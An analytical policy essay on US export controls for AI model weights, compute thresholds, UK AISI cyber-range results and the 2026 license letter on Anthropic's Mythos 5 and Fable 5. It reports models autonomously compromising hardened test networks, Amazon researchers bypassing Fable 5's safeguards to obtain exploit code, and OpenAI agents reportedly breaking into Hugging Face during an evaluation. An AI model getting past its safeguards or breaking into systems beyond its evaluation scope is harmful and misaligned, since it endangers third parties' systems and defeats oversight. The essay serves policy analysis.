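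Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's cyber ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point about how much damage to expect from releasing a hosted model with working safeguards, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if either model's weights leaked.

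### The December 2026 results

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which, unlike its earlier networks, had no weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

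| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

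The test conditions helped the models somewhat. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. But a test without safeguards suits a control on weights, because someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a smaller but still large jump between the two generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the company's easier challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

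### Setting the results against the threshold

BIS was right that the barriers would soon fall. About 15 months after it published the rule, a model could take over a simple company network without help, and by December 2026 two models could do the same to a hardened one. It is much less clear that models gained these abilities at 10^26 training operations.

The table compares AISI's results with what outsiders can say about compute. It leaves aside synthetic data and the exclusions based on published weights.

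| Model | Result on AISI's ranges | Training operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Undisclosed; Nesov guesses under 10^26 | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones, and later Cooling Tower | Undisclosed; may be over 10^26 | Perhaps |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished one range | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed Zero Energy | Undisclosed | Unknown |
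| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Undisclosed | Unknown |

If the guesses about Claude are right, the threshold would have separated Anthropic's models fairly well in April 2026, covering the one that could finish the attack but not the one that got halfway. The government later made a similar distinction by other means when it required a license for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But this is one comparison based on guesses, and a model that can carry out half of a network attack is still useful to an attacker who can do the rest.

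AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones includes only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it doesn't show how Grok 3 did. That result would be useful because outsiders were fairly confident that Grok 3 was above the threshold more than a year before Mythos Preview.

There is better evidence that compute can rank models wrongly in general ability. Kaplan's article compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower number is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets the losses beside scores on AECI, an index of overall capability:

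| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored far higher, mainly because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

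Loss doesn't measure compute directly, and 4E091 counted the operations used in reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't reflect. But OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model at release, and it seems likely that GPT-4.5 took more operations in total than o3. If so, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model.

The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

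### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take:

- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25;
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

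So by January 2027 a developer could match a model at the 2025 threshold with about 3 percent of the operations, and the new model would fall far below the threshold. BIS had judged that models with this level of ability would be dangerous enough to control. The entry had no mechanism for lowering the 10^26 figure as methods improved, so BIS would have had to amend it.

If Mythos Preview took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, an equally capable model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations about seven months later.

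These figures probably overstate how quickly small developers can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A gain measured near the frontier may therefore be smaller for someone trying to reproduce an old model with a thirtieth of the compute. Nesov's guess for the new methods of 2026 is also lower, at about threefold. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match the first version of Fable 5.

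Even at a slower rate, a fixed threshold would keep catching the largest new models while missing more and more of the dangerous smaller ones. That trade-off is reasonable for monitoring frontier models, but poor for keeping a particular ability, such as breaking into hardened networks, away from people who would misuse it.

### The argument over compute thresholds

The main arguments were already public when BIS wrote the rule. In a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A capability test needs a trained model, and by then someone may already have copied the weights to another country.

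Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and to base restrictions on the test results rather than on compute. BIS went further in 4E091, where the operation count itself triggered a license requirement, often with a presumption of denial. The only test of a model's abilities that could remove it from the entry was a comparison with published models. Catching some harmless models is acceptable if the only consequence is a report, but mistakes are much more serious when a company may lose a sale.

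Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. As evidence, Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones and to techniques that improve a model after training or while it runs. If regulators used thresholds anyway, Hooker recommended adjusting them over time and combining them with other measures of risk.

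Events since then mostly support Hooker's view of fixed thresholds, because reinforcement learning, better algorithms and longer running times have all weakened the link between training operations and ability. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim holds up better, because they also called compute an imperfect proxy that regulators should update and supplement. Anthropic's figures show that 10^26 was too high for a filter in 2026, but a lower threshold might still have worked.

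Anthropic drew that conclusion too. It had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 in January 2025 would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^24 in June 2026, so the proposal roughly offsets 17 months of better algorithms. The threshold would need another tenfold cut about 15 months later. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

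In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold. If McCandlish is right, at least one OpenAI model capable of a real break-in was below the 10^26 threshold and would probably have been outside 4E091 too. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so this explanation is weak evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

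Proposed international agreements to monitor compute would rely on finding large clusters. backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for such agreements, since a developer might reach dangerous capabilities on unmonitored hardware. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.

BIS promised to consider better measures of capability but never changed the threshold. The alternatives that have appeared since January 2025 also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, developers can change the result by changing how they train or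 test, and a limit on it could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Direct tests of hacking come closest to what an export control on cyber-capable models would need, but they are slow to build and soon become too easy. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions with the same name, so a license rule based on that test would have had to specify which version it covered and how many tokens the tester allowed. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer.

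## When the entry was in force, and how it was withdrawn

ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations for 22 months, from 13 January 2025 to 19 November 2026. Exporters did not have to comply with it for the first four months. Compliance was required for the remaining 18, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already announced that it would not enforce the entry. Whether a past transfer of weights broke the rules therefore depends partly on when it took place.

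### The dates

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before BIS published it in the Federal Register. BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, including the security conditions for facilities that stored weights. Some lawyers confused the effective date with the compliance date. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), for example, gives 15 May as the day the rule would have taken effect. By then the entry had been in the regulations for four months, and BIS needed another rule to remove it.

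| Period | What the regulations required for 4E091 weights | BIS's position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Nothing yet | Announced on 12–13 May that it would not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 to 14 January 2026 | A license or License Exception AIA, apparently without the three security paragraphs | No enforcement |
| 15 January to 18 November 2026 | A license or AIA, with the security paragraphs | No enforcement |
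| From 19 November 2026 | Nothing under 4E091 | Entry removed |

An American lab that wanted to give an Indian bank a copy of a closed model above the threshold would have needed no license in March 2025. In June 2025 the regulations required one, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial, but BIS had said it would take no action against a lab that didn't apply. By December 2026 the entry was gone, although the rules on end users and end uses still applied.

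The January 2026 date matters more for a lab that kept weights on its own servers abroad. In July 2025 it could apparently have copied a model to its server in India under AIA without meeting the three security paragraphs. From 15 January 2026 the same transfer required, on paper, a facility that met all three, including a yearly check by an outside assessor. A lab that had believed BIS eight months earlier, when it said not to worry about the rule, probably hadn't arranged any of this.

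Few companies can have been in this position, because it took a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

### What Commerce announced in May 2025

Accounts of the announcement give different dates because Commerce published two versions of the press release. According to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce dated the PDF 12 May and the web page 13 May. Commerce wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission in the PDF and "announced" one on the web page. Neither word means that the rule had been removed, and Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process of making a new rule.

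On its web page *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. It set no deadline for either. Only the instruction from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, that enforcement officials not enforce the rule took effect immediately.

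Commerce gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation and imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (Cooper and Lalwani, 2025) quotes another statement, in which BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

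None of these reasons concerned model weights. The web page doesn't mention weights, and it mentions AI models only to warn against using American chips to train and run Chinese models. The three guidance documents that BIS issued at the same time were also about chips.

The reasons still fit the weights control to some extent. The complaint about complexity fits well because of the rule on synthetic data, an exclusion that depended on a figure that may never have been published, and three conflicting accounts of how BIS would review applications. The complaint about second-tier countries also fits well, because their governments could negotiate for more chips but not for weights. The complaint about burdens is weaker, because the entry affected a handful of developers and AIA would have let them make most of the transfers they wanted, though the security conditions could have been expensive.

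But BIS had controlled weights in January 2025 specifically because a single diverted copy could spread anywhere and never be recovered. It didn't address that risk in its May announcement. Kessler promised to keep American AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries" without explaining how BIS would do that for weights after dropping the only entry written for them. BIS could have abandoned the chip quotas and kept a simpler version of 4E091, and it never explained publicly why it didn't. The most likely explanation is that the dispute was about chips, which were the source of the sales and the governments' anger, and that BIS dropped the weights control because it was in the same rule.

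### Non-enforcement and repeal

Unlike repeal, a decision not to enforce a regulation leaves its requirements legally in force. For exporters, the difference matters mainly because enforcement can resume later. Kessler or a successor could have reversed the instruction with another one, and in principle BIS could then have pursued transfers that companies had made in the meantime.

The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. For a transfer in June 2025, that period runs until June 2030, during the next presidential term. Removing the entry in November 2026 did not clearly remove the risk of a case, because repealing a regulation doesn't normally excuse violations committed while it was in force. A company that broke the rule only because it relied on the responsible agency's press release would have a good defense,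 and a case against it seems very unlikely, but it would still face some legal risk.

Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids people to deal with an item when they know that someone violated the regulations in exporting it. The law firm Steptoe explains that these dealings include storing, using and lending the item. If a lab sent weights abroad without a license that the text required, the data center that stored the file and the company that ran the model could both have violated the prohibition, even though neither had exported anything. They would have needed to know about the lab's violation, but the entry was published in the regulations.

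Non-enforcement also had different effects on weights and chips. BIS had controlled advanced chips since October 2022, and the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote those controls. When BIS stopped enforcing the new text, exporters could not easily tell which of the older requirements still applied. Hogan Lovells reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, in response to questions about one of them. BIS stated that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. For AI model weights, there was no older requirement that could still apply, because the rule contained the first export controls on them, as Steptoe noted.

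### What lawyers told exporters

In 2025 the law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients that the regulations were unchanged, but that for compliance purposes the announcement appeared to restore the earlier rules. It said 4E091 had "effectively been removed". Kirkland & Ellis similarly advised that the chip controls in place before January 2025 would continue to apply.

Others were more cautious. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, who told a BIS advisory committee that June that her advice would be "to comply with the rules as they are published". She was unwilling to have a client tell the government that something on a website had excused it from a rule in the Federal Register. She also noted that BIS officials were talking about tougher enforcement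 and a longer limitation period.

At the same meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, said some companies had been told they could still use the license exceptions created by the rule. This made little sense to them, since BIS had announced that it was getting rid of the rule. The problem mattered most for chips, because exporters of weights had no use for License Exception AIA if they didn't need a license in practice.

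Baker McKenzie was right about how BIS would behave, since BIS never enforced the entry, and Laird was right about what the law required. For weights, her advice would have been easy to follow when AIA covered the transfer. It would have been awkward otherwise, because the exporter would have had to apply for a license under a requirement that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce. It is unclear what BIS would have done with the application.

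The cautious view gained support in May 2026 because of GAO's decision. That month, Pillsbury advised exporters of "covered AI model weights in particular" to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has a limited time to use special procedures to overturn the rule, although the president can veto the attempt.

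Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step toward a new regulation, and that it just told the public how BIS would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted the first argument as it applied to the planned rescission. Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so Congress had no repeal to review. But GAO rejected the argument about enforcement discretion, because the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone.

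The harder question was whether that decision changed anyone's rights or obligations, because the act exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure that don't. GAO compared it with earlier cases:

- The Department of Education gave student borrowers a year in which it would not report missed payments to credit bureaus. GAO had treated this as exempt, because the payments were still due and interest kept building up.
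- The Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry. This was exempt too, since illegal entry had been an offense all along.
- The National Credit Union Administration announced in a press statement that some credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had found that this was not exempt, because it removed a duty.

GAO thought the AI Diffusion Rule case was similar to the one involving credit unions, because BIS had suspended the whole set of requirements rather than postponing penalties or choosing which cases to pursue. GAO listed the license requirement for model weights among the suspended requirements. Commerce had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and GAO quoted this as evidence that the decision affected more than the agency's internal operations.

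GAO's reasoning seems right. BIS set no date for enforcement to resume and expected nothing from exporters in the meantime, so for companies the result was hard to distinguish from a repeal. But GAO did not consider whether a company that had relied on the press release could be punished, and its decision did not require BIS to start enforcing the rule. Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress and had not said whether it would.

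By the middle of 2026, the control on model weights was legally in effect. BIS continued to ignore it, although the policy of doing so had arguably never taken effect. When Commerce imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models that June, it used individual letters.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the citation as 91 FR 74970. Readers who search the rule for "AI" will miss much of it, because BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead under a recent executive order.

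The repeal was a minor part of the rule, which mainly restricts the supply of computing power to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the repeal last in its summary, writing that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced and that the new rule formalized the rescission announced in May 2025. The summary doesn't mention model weights. In its list of main changes, BIS wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement for regional stability "and other regulatory changes" made by the earlier rule, without mentioning the weights control separately.

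The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the new controls on remote access but did not mention the repeal. It included the unusual detail that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Morrison Foerster spelled out what the repeal covered. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091 and a number of license exceptions, but kept two pieces:

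- License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which BIS created for the manufacture of advanced chips and related products.
- The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, which the AI Diffusion Rule had extended to more destinations.

ACM never covered model weights, and the surviving foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h), doesn't cover them either. The rule for models trained abroad, in section 734.9(l), applied only to weights described in 4E091, so without the entry it has nothing to apply to. If a French lab trains a closed model on American chips, the number of operations used in training no longer determines whether it needs permission from BIS to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank.

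BIS issued part of the promised replacement rule for chips but did not replace the control on weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the new license requirements apply to advanced chips, the equipment that contains them, and associated software and technology. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so anyone who wants a new entry for weights can still ask for one.

### Who welcomed the withdrawal, and who opposed it

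Chip companies, other technology firms, foreign governments and Republicans in Congress pressed for the rule to be withdrawn. Kharon named Nvidia as the most notable AI company to speak out, and observed that the reasons BIS gave in May 2025 matched the industry's criticisms. But Steptoe recorded that some AI companies publicly supported the rule.

In April 2025, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the entry. According to Cooper and Lalwani, the senators argued that the rule would push other countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or encourage them to build their own technology.

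The senators' argument is the best one against controlling weights, even if they had chips in mind. A foreign bank that can't get an American model for its own servers can download a Chinese one, and the best open models are only months behind. 4E091 would have given that bank a reason to do so. The counterargument is that API access would have stayed open, so the entry would have pushed away only customers who insisted on holding the weights themselves. Those customers include important ones, such as foreign ministries and armed forces.

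Opposition to the withdrawal was mostly about chips too. In July 2025 Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the administration to reinstate parts of the rule, though they conceded to critics that it was overly complicated. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025), they worried mainly that American companies would build their largest data centers abroad, and they wanted a replacement that kept most of this infrastructure in the United States.

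A year later Warren accused BIS of opening a loophole for chip factories. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she argued that a separate rule on checking chip designers had relied on the worldwide license requirement and became ineffective when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. Tom's Hardware reported a similar complaint from critics, who said non-enforcement had let Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China buy advanced chips.

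The critics' strongest evidence doesn't apply to weights. They could argue that non-enforcement had weakened chip controls that existed before 2025. For weights, non-enforcement only restored the situation of December 2024, before 4E091 existed, and nobody in these disputes pointed to a model that had gone abroad because BIS didn't enforce the entry.

One request from Warren and Rounds does bear on weights. They wanted any replacement to impose "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities". The conditions of License Exception AIA would have done this for leading models that developers kept abroad. The November 2026 rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, which helps BIS find out who is using the chips but is a different task from preventing theft of the weights.

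## The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic imposing a license requirement on two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department did not use ECCN 4E091 to restrict them, although it was still in the regulations. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

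### Three letters

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against tasks such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. The letter expressly included deemed exports,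 so the requirement covered foreign staff at Anthropic's US offices.

Most news reports said "foreign nationals", which is slightly too broad because the EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes foreign citizens with green cards. The definition does include foreign engineers on temporary work visas.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The letter also told Anthropic to file any license applications through BIS's online portal and said the license requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

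The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Even a nationality check at login would not have been enough for many business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's internal tools might send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign employees who never logged in to it.

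Two more letters followed, both addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | License required for every destination and every foreign person | Same |
| 26 June | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Still required |
| 30 June | No license required | No license required |

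Lutnick wrote in the second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

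Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. This makes sense if Commerce was mainly concerned with who could use the models. Officials could check a short list of organizations, but Fable 5 was open to the public, and its safety depended on the disputed safeguards.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter's statement that a license was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It still limited Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations and continued coordinating with the government about adding others, including partners abroad.

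### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The first letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

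The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It objected that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

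Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

This is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the next bypass. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so the safeguards had to block access to considerable capabilities. A working bypass was a reason to check how well the safeguards worked, even if it gave attackers little.

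But Anthropic also reported that Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to be taken offline on a Friday evening. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved its deployment.

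Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The company supports the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process for using it.

A political dispute with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

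BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government hasn't published an assessment that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

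### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a named company that it needs a license for a specified item or transaction. Several of the EAR's end-use rules authorize these letters. Lutnick cited section 744.22, a rule on military intelligence that dates from BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

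Paragraph (a) of that section prohibits exporting any item subject to the EAR without a license if the exporter knows it is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence use or user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or any country in Country Groups E:1 or E:2. Like other end-use rules, it applies even to items that aren't on the Commerce Control List.

Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a license regardless of what the exporter knows, if BIS decides that there is an unacceptable risk of such use or diversion. It can notify the exporter through the Federal Register or "individually by specific notice", as it did with Anthropic.

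Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to require licenses for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a wider restriction. It describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter, which covered every foreign person, as unprecedented.

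An is-informed letter appeals to officials because it is faster than a published rule. BIS could have issued a rule without taking comments first, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it would still have had to draft and publish it. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter also doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce could therefore impose the license requirement alone, though those departments review license applications and could have had a say if Anthropic had applied.

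The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the license requirement, since the June letter contained no test for Anthropic to meet.

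### The letter compared with 4E091

The two controls had almost nothing in common beyond their worldwide reach.

| | 4E091 | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exclusions | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| What the control restricted | Transfers of weights | Transfers of the models, which Anthropic took to include remote use |
| Foreign staff in the US | Exempt if permanent employees of a company based in a partner destination | License required |
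| Standing exceptions | License Exception AIA | None |
| Stated reason | Regional stability and anti-terrorism | Military-intelligence risk and emerging technology |
| Notice | Four months from publication for most requirements | None |
| How it ended | Published rule | Another letter |

Because BIS named the models, nobody had to count training operations to see whether Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had passed 10^26, trace synthetic data, or compare the models with the best published one. But the letter didn't cover rivals' equally capable models, and BIS would probably have to send another when Anthropic released a successor. A compute threshold automatically applies to every developer and to future models, though it may pick out the wrong ones.

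The biggest difference between 4E091 and the June 2026 requirement is that 4E091 restricted copies of the weights and left API access open. In June 2026 the weights hadn't leaked, and the worry was about what people could do with a model on Anthropic's servers. A developer can monitor a hosted model, block a user or improve a filter overnight, but can't do any of this with stolen weights. An attack using a hosted model can still do permanent damage, but the case for a worldwide license requirement is weaker when the developer can fix the problem.

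The June letter was also much harsher on employees than 4E091. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models, including those whom 4E091 exempted. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Commerce may have come to agree, because two weeks later it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5.

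An emergency is a fair reason to skip a four-month delay. Without one, though, Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, including those using Mythos 5 to defend networks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) put the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, but Commerce could not have used it to get the same result as the license requirement, because it did not restrict API use. Enforcing it would also have revived an obligation for every other developer with a large closed model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it unlikely that Commerce could have used an ECCN because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but that rescission had left the entry in place.

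### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's letter could cover ordinary users only if exchanging messages with the model counted as exporting it. That would have to be true both for a French student in Boston who sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer from a server in Virginia, and for a friend in Paris who does the same.

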